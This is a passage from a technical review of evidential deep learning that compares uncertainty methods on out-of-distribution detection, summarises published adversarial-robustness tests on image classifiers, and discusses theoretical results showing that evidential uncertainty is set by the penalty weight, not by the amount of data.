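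| Credal wrapper | 91.8% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

The standard evidential network scored below plain softmax in all four columns. The gaps are small on CIFAR-10, where the evidential scores for far images varied by about two points between runs. On ImageNet the gaps are about four points, well beyond that variation, and Posterior Network was barely better than chance.

These scores may understate what a carefully tuned evidential network can do. Hofman and colleagues used a final penalty weight of 1 on CIFAR-10, and the λ experiments and Re-EDL results suggest that a much weaker penalty would have improved detection. Choosing the weight fairly is difficult, though, because users can't tune for unfamiliar inputs without knowing what they will look like.

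The best scores came from methods that compare several networks. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble but records the lowest and highest probability they give each class. Its uncertainty score is the difference between the largest and smallest entropy possible within those limits. This score beat the ensemble's usual one in every column without further training, so the choice of score matters as well as the networks.

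DDU, like DIP-EDL, combines a classifier with Gaussian densities for its features. It did well on CIFAR-10 but scored almost ten points below softmax on images that resemble ImageNet's. DIP-EDL's good results on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to problems with many similar classes.

Another feature-based method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from a class average relative to the spread of that class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, combined it with features from an early and a late layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC over SVHN, 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, and random noise was 94.8%, higher than all the baselines, including an evidential network. An ensemble of five networks scored 88.3%, and a method based on the distance to the nearest training images scored 89.7%.

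The comparison favours the Mahalanobis method, because its final stage trained on 5,000 SVHN images and on random noise. The SVHN test images were different, but the training had still included two of the three kinds of unfamiliar input. An ablation within the same method is more useful. When Ray added a loss term that pulls each image's features towards its class average, classification accuracy improved, but AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. As with Posterior Network's encoder, features that suit the known classes better can make unfamiliar images harder to recognise.

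## Does the uncertainty survive adversarial changes to the input?

The unfamiliar images in the previous tests were ordinary images from other sources, but an attacker can also alter an image to mislead a network. The attacker uses the network's gradients to calculate a small change, called an adversarial perturbation, that is often too small for a person to notice. An undefended evidential network can't withstand such changes, and on CIFAR-10 quite small ones make its uncertainty useless for finding wrong answers.

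Adversarial changes are much more damaging than random noise of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Suppose each one affects the gap between two logits with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255 of the brightness range in the worst direction shifts the gap by 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.02. Tests with noisy images are therefore weak evidence of resistance to attacks.

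### Attacks on the class and attacks on the uncertainty

An attacker can alter the input to change either the predicted class (a label attack) or how certain the network appears to be (an uncertainty attack). Suppose a network outputs the Dirichlet parameters (9, 2, 1) for an image of the first class, which give a vacuity of 0.25.

- A label attack might change the output to (2, 9, 1). The prediction is now wrong, but vacuity and differential entropy stay the same, because neither depends on the order of the classes.
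- An uncertainty attack might change it to (1.2, 1.1, 1). The prediction is still right, but vacuity rises to 0.91, so the system would probably withhold the answer. An attacker can also do the reverse and make an unfamiliar image look well supported.

Researchers disagree about whether a good network should become uncertain about an altered image, which would expose the attack, or give the same output as before. Kopetzki and colleagues argue for the same output, because the change makes no difference to a person looking at the image.

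### The 2018 test

Sensoy and colleagues hoped that the network would become uncertain when given adversarial images. They used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how the loss depends on each pixel and then, in a single step, changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. They used each network's own weights to compute the attacks against it, and tested a range of attack strengths. They left out the ensemble because its training had already included adversarial examples.

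On MNIST, the dropout network had the highest accuracy on the altered digits, but its wrong predictions still had high confidence. The evidential network was less accurate, but its wrong predictions had much higher uncertainty. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, its wrong predictions again had higher uncertainty than those of the other networks. According to the abstract, the method achieves unprecedented success in "endurance against adversarial perturbations".

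Sensoy and colleagues plotted accuracy and the entropy of the predictions separately against the strength of the attack. The plots show only that entropy rose as accuracy fell, not whether wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones at a given strength. A user who wants to use entropy to withhold wrong answers needs them to have higher entropy. The experiment also tested only one kind of attack, which was weak.

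### Four Dirichlet models under repeated attacks

Kopetzki and colleagues ran a harder test in 2020 on four models: the standard evidential network, a Prior Network with the reversed loss, a Posterior Network and a network distilled from an ensemble. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tables of measurements, one describing regions of images and the other containing electric currents from motors. They trained each model five times and averaged the results.

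Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recalculates the gradients after each one, and moves the image back within an allowed radius whenever it leaves. They tried radii from 0.1 to 4, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a change of radius 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels.

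The table shows the effect of label attacks on CIFAR-10. AUPR measures how well differential entropy separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The scores imply that correct predictions are the positive class, so a random ranking would have an AUPR about equal to the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | AUPR, unaltered | Accuracy, radius 0.2 | AUPR, radius 0.2 | Accuracy, radius 0.5 | AUPR, radius 0.5 |
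|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential | 89.8% | 97.9% | 48.8% | 57.2% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Posterior Network | 89.5% | 98.7% | 51.7% | 56.2% | 13.2% | 7.8% |
| Prior Network | 88.2% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 37.6% |
| Ensemble distillation | 86.1% | 97.6% | 59.1% | 78.3% | 20.5% | 18.1% |

Much of the fall in the evidential network's AUPR, from 97.9% to 10.2%, reflects the fall in accuracy. With only 11.5% of answers right, a random ranking would score about 11.5%, so the network's uncertainty ranking had become uninformative rather than reversed. Most of the useful signal had already gone at radius 0.2, where the AUPR was only eight points above chance.

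The Prior Network kept the most accuracy, and Kopetzki and colleagues suggest this may be because it was trained on out-of-distribution images. But its AUPR was well below chance at radius 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to have lower uncertainty than its right ones. The distilled network had the most informative uncertainty at radius 0.2.

Handwritten digits were much harder to attack than the motor measurements. The evidential network still classified 96.8% of the digits correctly at radius 0.5 and 73.1% at radius 2. Its accuracy on the motor measurements fell from 99.0% to 35.3% at radius 0.1.

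### Why a single step gave a better impression

Kopetzki and colleagues also ran the one-step attack, so their results can be compared with the 2018 test. The table covers the evidential network on CIFAR-10. The last two rows show how well differential entropy separates altered images from the originals, measured by AUPR. The two groups are the same size, so a random ranking would have an AUPR of 50%.

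| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one step | 71.4% | 29.6% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| Accuracy, repeated steps | 71.7% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Detecting altered images, one step | 57.8% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Detecting altered images, repeated steps | 48.4% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 42.5% |

With the one-step attack, predictions tend to be more uncertain for strongly altered images than for the originals, as in 2018. With repeated steps, predictions for these images are slightly less uncertain than for the originals, and the attack causes more errors.

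This may be because both attacks raise the cross-entropy of the expected probabilities, which is much higher for a confident wrong answer than for an output with no evidence. If the first class is correct, this loss is 0.29 for the output (9, 2, 1), 1.10 for (1, 1, 1), which has no evidence, and 2.40 for (1, 9, 1), which is confidently wrong. A single large step follows gradients that are accurate only near the original image, so it may well end where the network has little evidence for any class. An attack that recalculates the gradients can continue until the network makes a confident error. Kopetzki and colleagues give the example of a frog image that, after small changes, the network classified as a deer or a bird, with a total concentration at least as high as for the original.

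Some of the other models did worse. A model that was more certain about every altered image than about every original would have an AUPR of about 31%. The Posterior Network and the distilled network both scored about 31% at radius 4, so they were more certain about nearly all the strongly altered images than about the originals.

Detecting altered inputs did work in some cases. On MNIST, the Prior Network separated altered digits from the originals with an AUPR of 97.1% at radius 0.5 and 92.1% at radius 2. The Posterior Network reached 99.0% on the motor measurements at radius 4, probably because its density model works better on tabular data than on images. Neither network matched these results on CIFAR-10.

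The choice of uncertainty score also affects detection. On MNIST at radius 1, the evidential network's differential entropy detected altered digits with an AUPR of 75.9%, while its total concentration, which ranks images in the same order as vacuity, reached 42.7%. How the evidence was divided among the classes was apparently more informative here than how much evidence there was.

### Attacking the uncertainty directly

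The attacks so far aim to change the predicted class, so any change in uncertainty is a side effect. Kopetzki and colleagues also introduced attacks that target differential entropy directly. They tested how well the models could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's house numbers when one of the two groups was altered. The table shows the results for the evidential network. AUROC is easier to interpret here because a random ranking always scores 50%.

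| | Unaltered | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CIFAR-10 images, AUPR | 80.3% | 62.4% | 45.4% | 21.7% | 17.9% |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images, AUROC | 88.0% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 24.6% | 15.5% |
| Altered house numbers, AUPR | 80.3% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 34.6% | 28.0% |
| Altered house numbers, AUROC | 88.0% | 72.0% | 60.7% | 47.9% | 42.1% |

When the attacker altered the familiar images, a radius of 0.2 reduced the ranking to chance, and a radius of 0.5 mostly reversed it. Altering the house numbers did less damage, but a radius of 0.5 still left the ranking no better than chance.

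The other models were no more robust. Without an attack, the Posterior Network and the distilled network both had an AUROC of 87.0%, and the Prior Network had 62.4%. Attacks of radius 0.5 on the familiar images lowered their AUROCs to 30.2%, 29.3% and 13.8%, respectively.

Vacuity also performed poorly on unaltered images. When the researchers ranked images by total concentration, the evidential network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 61.2%, compared with 88.0% when they used differential entropy. For separating digits from Japanese characters, the figures were 35.9% and 81.2%. The loss they list for this network is the squared error without the evidence penalty, which may explain the low scores for total concentration. Vacuity may therefore work better in a network trained with the penalty than these results suggest.

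### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

A failed attack doesn't show that a network is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee. A user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no change to the image within a certain radius can reverse it. With two possible answers, the radius is σ × z, where z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability equal to the majority's share. If σ is 0.1 and 99% of the copies agree, z is 2.33 and the radius is 0.23.

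Kopetzki and colleagues applied this to the decision between "familiar" and "unfamiliar". They set a threshold on differential entropy for each model and counted the images with a guaranteed correct decision. The results for the evidential network were:

| Noise, σ | CIFAR-10 images guaranteed "familiar" | House numbers guaranteed "unfamiliar" | CIFAR-10 images guaranteed "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
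| 0.1 | 53.2% | 54.9% | 43.0% |
| 0.2 | 58.3% | 48.1% | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 13.1% | 94.3% | 82.8% |

The last column contains guaranteed mistakes, where the majority answer is wrong and no small change to the image can correct it. At σ = 0.5, the noise probably makes almost every image look unfamiliar. The 94.3% for house numbers then doesn't show that the network can tell the two groups apart, because it also classifies most CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. The Prior Network had the opposite problem at this noise level. It classified all the CIFAR-10 images as familiar with a guarantee, but none of the house numbers as unfamiliar. A detector that always gives the same answer is stable but useless, so guarantees have to be high for both groups.

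At σ = 0.5, training on noisy images raised the share of CIFAR-10 images for which the evidential network's decision was guaranteed correct from 13.1% to 63.9%, while the share for house-number images fell only from 94.3% to 85.6%. But 34.2% of the CIFAR-10 images still had a guaranteed wrong decision. Training on adversarial images did not give a similar balance between the two sets of images, and no method made the models equally reliable on both.

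### The evidence penalty under attack

The evidence penalty is meant to reduce misleading evidence, so it might help against attacks. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues tested this using a one-step attack on CIFAR-100 networks trained with exponential evidence and the marginal-likelihood loss. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low as the attack became stronger and accuracy fell. With a larger penalty, vacuity rose under attack, but accuracy was lower.

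This is the same trade-off as on unaltered images. Like the 2018 test, this one used a one-step attack and reported the overall level of vacuity, so it doesn't show whether vacuity would rise under repeated steps or whether it would separate right answers from wrong ones.

Adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data, was also sensitive to the penalty. When Pandey and colleagues trained on one-step adversarial images, the ordinary evidential network learned poorly with penalty weights of both 0.1 and 1. Adding GRED's reward for correct evidence gave much better accuracy on altered test images. A weight of 1 also severely reduces the exponential network's accuracy on unaltered images, but a weight of 0.1 reduces it only slightly. Altered images are harder to classify, so the penalty may leave more of them with almost no evidence.

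### Training the evidence to stay the same

In July 2026, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, proposed a method called evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). It trains the network to give nearly the same Dirichlet distribution before and after an attack. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the concentration parameters and take their logarithms.
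2. Search with PGD for an altered image whose log parameters differ as much as possible from those of the original.
3. Compute the marginal-likelihood loss and the evidence penalty on the original image.
4. Add a weighted penalty for the difference between the two sets of log parameters, and update the network to reduce the total.

The logarithm makes the method sensitive to relative changes. If the logarithm of each concentration parameter changes by at most 0.1, each parameter and their total change by at most a factor of about 1.11, and the expected probabilities change by at most a factor of 1.22. For the output (9, 2, 1), vacuity would stay between 0.23 and 0.28. Training doesn't guarantee such a limit, however, because it only reduces the differences that the search finds.

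Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other forms of adversarial training. AT trains directly on altered images, while TRADES penalizes differences between the outputs for the original and altered images. Methods with the suffix AWP also perturb the network's weights during training. IKL-AT uses the same measure of difference as EV-AT but applies it to ordinary logits, and TRADES-EMFF also includes Dirichlet outputs. All the methods used the same architectures, number of epochs and types of image augmentation, with three runs each.

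In the main tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The test attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks that needs no tuning. The researchers measured selective classification with AUGRC, the share of all images that the system answers wrongly, averaged over all levels of coverage (lower is better). The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with basic augmentation. The last column, AUROC, measures how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones.

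| Method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, unaltered | AUGRC, attacked | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 97.5% |
| AT-AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 96.6% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 3.8% | 12.8% | 93.0% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 3.6% | 11.3% | 93.9% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.5% | 11.3% | 93.2% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 3.7% | 14.0% | 93.2% |
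| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.2% | 10.7% | 97.0% |

EV-AT has the best overall balance, but it isn't best on every measure. IKL-AT was slightly more accurate under attack, and plain adversarial training ranked its errors slightly better. When a different augmentation was used, coverage of the attacked images at a risk of 5% was only 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. Sournac and colleagues report substantially higher coverage for EV-AT.

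The gains were less consistent on other datasets. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, EV-AT had 27.8% accuracy under attack and an AUGRC of 26.3%, worse than IKL-AT's 30.8% and 24.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, EV-AT beat IKL-AT on both measures, but by only about 0.5 to 1 point under attack.

Most of the robustness comes from the alignment penalty. Without it, accuracy fell to 1.0% under attack and 39.3% on unaltered images. The evidential loss contributed less. Replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy under attack from 56.2% to 55.2% and raised the AUGRC from 10.6% to 11.7%. Searching for altered images that raised the cross-entropy, rather than ones that changed the evidence, gave about the same results.

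Adversarial training as a whole greatly improved accuracy under attack. In a second set of tests, Sournac and colleagues limited the total change to a radius of 128/255, almost the same as the 0.5 in the 2020 study. EV-AT's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over unaltered and attacked images, was 83.0%. Even if it classified every unaltered image correctly, its accuracy under attack was at least 66%, compared with 11.5% for the undefended evidential network in 2020. The networks and attacks were different, but the gap is too large for those differences to be the main reason.

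### Did the tests attack the uncertainty score?

Uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which is surprising because attacks should make this harder. IKL-AT's AUROC was 93.2% on attacked images and 81.4% on unaltered ones, and the other methods show the same pattern. A likely reason is that AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't change the class. The right answers then come from unaltered images and most of the wrong ones from altered images, so the two groups are easier to separate.

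The results with PGD support this explanation. A 100-step PGD attack caused fewer errors than AutoAttack but produced a worse AUGRC. For IKL-AT with one type of augmentation, it was 14.1%, compared with 12.1% for AutoAttack. The AUROC follows from the accuracy a and the AUGRC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

The second term is the lowest possible AUGRC at that accuracy, and the first is the amount that misranked errors add. IKL-AT and EV-AT both had an accuracy of about 60% under the PGD attack, which gives each an AUROC of roughly 75% to 80%. When all methods used entropy as their score, EV-AT's lead in AUGRC over the best competitor, TRADES-AWP, was also small under this attack, at 0.3 points with one augmentation and 0.1 with another.

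None of these test attacks was adapted to the uncertainty score. EV-AT's training includes a search for changes in the evidence, but Sournac and colleagues evaluated it with AutoAttack and PGD, which are designed to change the predicted class. An attacker who knew that the system withheld uncertain answers would look for an image that produced a wrong prediction with low entropy. For an image of the first class, changing the output from (9, 2, 1) to (2, 3, 1) would cause an error, but a threshold on entropy would probably catch it. Changing the output to (1, 9, 1) would cause an error with entropy low enough to pass the threshold. An attacker who wanted to disable the system could instead raise the entropy of right answers until the system withheld nearly every answer.

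Kopetzki and colleagues came closer by attacking differential entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as well as the predicted label, but they didn't target both in a single attack either. A combined attack could do more damage than the separate ones, and EV-AT's coverage under such an attack remains unknown.

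## Does the output measure what the model does not know?

More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. If an evidential classifier measures this uncertainty, its estimates for familiar inputs should fall as the training set grows and approach zero with unlimited data. Tests of abstention and tests on unfamiliar images don't check this, because they only compare the uncertainty scores that one trained network gives to different inputs.

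Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) turned the requirement into two conditions in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*. First, adding examples must never raise the average uncertainty and must at some point lower it. Second, with unlimited examples, the output must narrow to a single point at the true class probabilities.

They studied these two conditions on a coin, a two-class problem where the same input recurs with different labels. Bayesian updating meets both conditions. From a uniform prior, it gives Dir(8, 4) after 7 heads in 10 tosses and Dir(701, 301) after 700 heads in 1,000, so vacuity falls from 0.17 to 0.002.

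### What a label can check

Predicted probabilities can be checked against labels. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a prediction of 0.7 for heads has an average squared error of 0.42, summed over both outcomes, while predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 each have an error of 0.50. A loss that is lowest on average for the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Training with such a loss lets a network learn probabilities even though each label records only one outcome.

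One outcome per case can't distinguish between distributions over probabilities that have the same mean. Dir(1, 1) expresses complete ignorance about a coin's bias and Dir(50, 50) near certainty that the coin is fair, but both predict heads with probability 0.5. If someone tosses many coins once each, the results fit both distributions equally well. Tossing each coin twice would help, because the chance of two heads is one third under Dir(1, 1) and about one quarter under Dir(50, 50).

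*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) builds on this idea with a test that requires several independent labels for each input and compares the predicted distribution with how often those labels agree. Most training sets have only one label per input, which reduces the test to ordinary calibration. CIFAR-10H is an exception.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test that works with one label per input. It groups the inputs for which the model predicts the same distribution and compares the share of positive labels in each group with the distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which would pool all the groups with the same mean. But the test can't show whether the spread is the right size. Multiplying all of a passing model's concentration parameters by ten would leave the groups and their means unchanged, so the model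 would still pass. Hoarau also proves that, for a model that passes, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean.

Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of a correct distribution to learn from. Each input has one fixed set of true class probabilities, not a population of them to sample, so no dataset could contain the right distribution for a network to copy. Since a distribution over these probabilities can only express a belief, they conclude that learning one has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences how much uncertainty remains.

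### Losses that favour certainty

Two of the 2018 losses average an ordinary loss, squared error or cross-entropy, over the whole Dirichlet. This average is never lower than the loss at the mean. Without a penalty, narrowing the distribution around the same mean therefore always reduces the loss, and the best output is a single point at the observed frequency. Bengs and colleagues proved this for every loss that is convex in the predicted probabilities. For a coin, that point is 0.7 after either 7 heads in 10 tosses or 700 in 1,000, and 1 after a single toss that lands heads.

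A penalty for departing from the uniform Dirichlet distribution prevents this collapse, but unlike a Bayesian prior, its influence does not fade as data accumulate. Bayesian updating uses the prior once for the whole dataset, whereas the evidential penalty applies to every training example and so grows with the data.

The 2022 paper contains two theorems about this penalty. According to the first, the output does not narrow to the true probabilities when the penalty's weight λ is too large. According to the second, the best output is a single point for any amount of data when λ is too small. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0. It is minus infinity, so a single point has an infinite penalty for any positive λ and can never be the best output. This invalidates the second theorem. A stronger version of the first theorem's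 conclusion still holds, because Shen and colleagues show that, for any positive λ, the output does not narrow to a point.

Bengs and his co-authors also ran a simulation with a fair coin and the squared error. The table shows the entropy of the best distribution in bits, averaged over ten runs. They divided the range of probabilities into 1,000 bins, so a uniform distribution has an entropy of 9.97 and a single point has 0.

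| λ | 100 tosses | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

In the table from Bengs and colleagues, the uncertainty clearly shrinks in every row as the number of tosses grows, and multiplying λ by ten has about the same effect as discarding nine tenths of the tosses. This suggests that their simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset. If it had applied one penalty per example, as in the loss that the theorems cover, the number of tosses would have cancelled out. They take the entropy that remains after 100,000 tosses as support for their theory, but the table shows only how strongly λ, an arbitrary setting, controls the uncertainty.

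### Is there a better loss?

Existing losses fail, but it might still be possible to design one that works. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for an equivalent of a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the reported distribution matches the learner's actual belief.

A short calculation shows the difficulty. If the loss compares a reported distribution with a label, the loss a learner expects is

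(probability of heads) × (loss if heads) + (probability of tails) × (loss if tails).

The expected loss of a report depends on the learner's belief only through that belief's mean. Dir(1, 1) and Dir(50, 50) have the same mean, so a learner expects the same loss from any given report whichever of the two it believes. No loss can therefore make reporting the true belief the uniquely best choice in both cases.

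The theorem of Bengs and colleagues goes further and rules out many losses for which honesty would merely be one of the best choices. It covers two kinds of loss:

- losses that change almost continuously and depend on the mean, so that a report gets a lower loss exactly when it gives the label a higher expected probability
- losses that sometimes favour a report with a lower expected probability for the label, provided that they also treat errors between classes roughly alike

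Losses that push the output towards a point tend to belong to the first group, and losses that pull it strongly towards the uniform distribution tend to belong to the second. The two groups don't cover every possible loss, so the paper concludes only that there "seems to be" no suitable loss.

Shen and colleagues point out another limit of the theorem, which is that it concerns only losses that compare a distribution with labels. Ensemble distillation compares the distribution with the probabilities that other networks predict. One can sample those predictions, so a suitable loss exists for copying their spread.

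### Comparing the output with repeated training

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compare the output with a "reference distribution", which shows how much the prediction for a given input depends on the particular training set. To build it, they draw a new training set of the same size from the same source, train an ordinary network on it and record the probability it predicts for that input, then repeat this many times.

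The method needs unlimited access to the source of the data, so it works only in simulations. Jürgens and colleagues don't treat the resulting reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network, the loss and the training algorithm. It also doesn't reflect errors that all the networks share. If they all predict 0.9 where the true probability is 0.7, the reference distribution is narrow and centred on 0.9.

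They proved three results about how evidential outputs relate to it:

- With the marginal-likelihood loss and no penalty, many Dirichlet distributions fit the data equally well, so training does not determine the spread.
- With an expected loss and no penalty, a single point is a best output if the network is flexible enough.
- With a penalty for departing from a fixed distribution, some value of λ and some input always exist for which the output differs from the reference.

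The last result does not rule out a good match with a well-chosen λ, so they searched for one experimentally. They generated two-class data in which the probability of class 1 was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), with training inputs x between 0 and 0.5. To estimate the reference, they drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 points). The ordinary and evidential networks had the same hidden layers and differed only in their number of outputs, one and two respectively.

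Without a penalty, the expected cross-entropy produced very narrow 95% ranges, and the concentration parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the ranges, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially above 0.5, where there was no training data. The marginal-likelihood loss produced wider ranges, but they could vary greatly between runs on the same data. Trying six values of λ from 0 to 0.5 didn't bring the distributions much closer to the reference. Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data, which is unrelated to how much can be learned from the data.

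### One target for several losses

Shen and colleagues worked out exactly what this budget is for several methods. They proved that the losses of Belief Matching, Posterior Network and the reversed Prior Network are equivalent, apart from the Prior Network's extra term for unfamiliar examples. All three methods assume a categorical likelihood, meaning the probability of a label is the class probability. For each training example, their losses pull the output towards Belief Matching's target, which is 1 + 1/λ for the labelled class and 1 for the others.

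When the labels for an input vary, the best output averages the parameters of these targets. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.7 and 0.3, and λ is 0.1. The target is (11, 1) for 70% of the labels and (1, 11) for the rest, and the weighted average is (8, 4). In general, the best output is

Dir(1 + p(y|x) / λ),

where p(y|x) stands for the true class probabilities. Carlotti and colleagues used the same formula to explain underconfidence. It assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the lowest loss, and the number of training examples does not appear in it.

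The table applies the formula to the same two classes with three penalty weights.

| λ | Parameters | Vacuity | Mutual information | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.7, 1.3) | 0.67 | 0.140 | 0.545 |
| 0.1 | (8, 4) | 0.17 | 0.040 | 0.597 |
| 0.01 | (71, 31) | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.609 |

Dir(8, 4) is also the Bayesian posterior after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and Dir(71, 31) is the posterior after 70 heads in 100. A network trained with λ = 0.1 therefore outputs the uncertainty that is right for ten tosses, even if it was trained on millions. The aleatoric measure, expected entropy, also depends on λ, although it should equal 0.611, the true entropy of a 0.7/0.3 split, in every row.

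The formula also explains why Jürgens and her co-authors found no value of λ that worked in general. For a fair coin, the observed share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.05 after 100 tosses. With λ = 0.01, the best output is Dir(51, 51), whose standard deviation is nearly the same, at 0.049. After 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation of the observed share falls to 0.016, but with the same λ the Dirichlet's stays at 0.049.

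One could make λ smaller as the dataset grows. For N tosses of a coin, setting λ to 1/N gives exactly the Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues considered a λ that shrinks with the data, but objected that someone outside the network would then control its uncertainty. Real classifiers pose another problem, because N would have to be the number of relevant examples near each input, which varies. The density model in DIP-EDL, the pseudo-count method described earlier, estimates that number.

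The original 2018 squared-error loss has no such simple formula. Shen and colleagues show that a version with an unmasked penalty also has a fixed target, but that target isn't a standard Dirichlet. The original penalty masks the labelled class. The two-class calculation for boundary inputs used this masked penalty, and its result also didn't depend on the amount of data. I-EDL falls outside the theorem because its weights depend on the network's output, but Shen and colleagues expect it to fit some other target that is just as arbitrary.

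### The sample-size experiment

Shen and colleagues checked the prediction by training evidential networks on image datasets of different sizes. On a separate test set, accuracy rose with more training data, but average mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. Networks trained on points in a plane behaved the same way. In a second experiment, the researchers varied λ, and the networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty changed with it.

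Uncertainty can even rise with more training data. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) lists this among the method's pathologies, and Grefsrud and colleagues observed it in their two-class test. One possible cause follows from the formula. After a single toss of a fair coin, the observed frequency is 0 or 1, and with λ = 0.1 the best output is Dir(11, 1) or Dir(1, 11), with a standard deviation of 0.08. After many tosses, the frequency is close to 0.5 and the best output is Dir(6, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.14. The total concentration is 12 in both cases, but a Dirichlet with a given total is wider when its mean is in the middle than when it is near a corner. A network that overfits a small dataset also predicts probabilities that are too extreme, so its standard deviation could grow as more data correct them.

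### Can the score be useful anyway?

A score can rank inputs well without measuring what the model does not know. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative values, and say this probably explains the good results on that task. Interpreting the method as an energy detector leads to the same conclusion.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies evidential learning to a model of how people click on search results. It accepts that the loss doesn't lead to the right distribution and treats the output as a heuristic. An entropy penalty and early stopping keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, so its width depends partly on when training stops.

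Ranking isn't enough when a user needs to know how much uncertainty remains. If a hospital adds 10,000 labelled scans to the training data and vacuity on familiar scans stays at 0.17, the score doesn't show whether the new scans helped. Vacuity scores also aren't comparable between networks trained with different values of λ.

For a single decision with known losses, only the mean of the Dirichlet matters. Jessica, in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that someone who acts only on a calibrated prediction can't do better than to treat it as the true probability. The spread matters for deciding whether to gather more information before acting. For a coin, seeing one more head moves the expected probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.67 under Dir(1, 1), but only to 0.505 under Dir(50, 50). Jessica also sees value in stating such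 uncertainty to communicate beliefs and diagnose a model's errors, even if no loss function can train a model to express it.

Another reply is based on subjective logic. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki describe the evidential output as an opinion relative to a base rate, the probability of each class before any evidence. On this reading, the reference distribution is the wrong standard for the Dirichlet, because the Dirichlet does not estimate how predictions would vary across training sets.

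But subjective logic still requires evidence to accumulate. In Jøsang's urn example, someone draws seven red balls and one black one, and ten times as many draws would give ten times as much evidence. The losses in Shen's theorem would give the same amount in both cases. Subjective logic explains how to reason with evidence, but not why a number that λ determines should count as evidence. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* similarly argues that the link between the two lacks a rigorous justification, and uses possibility theory as the foundation instead.

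### Adding uncertainty about the model

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to training only one network. Because the method leaves out the other networks that the same data could have produced, it cannot represent uncertainty about which network is right. They propose producing several such networks first, then training an evidential network to reproduce the variation among them.

Ensemble distillation already does this with networks trained from different random starting points. Their version, bootstrap distillation, also varies the data by training each of 100 ordinary classifiers on a random 80% of the training examples. It then distils the classifiers' predictions in the same way.

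With more data, the 100 classifiers should agree more closely on familiar inputs, so the target becomes narrower. In the sample-size experiment, average mutual information fell steadily towards zero for bootstrap distillation as the training set grew, but not for the other evidential methods.

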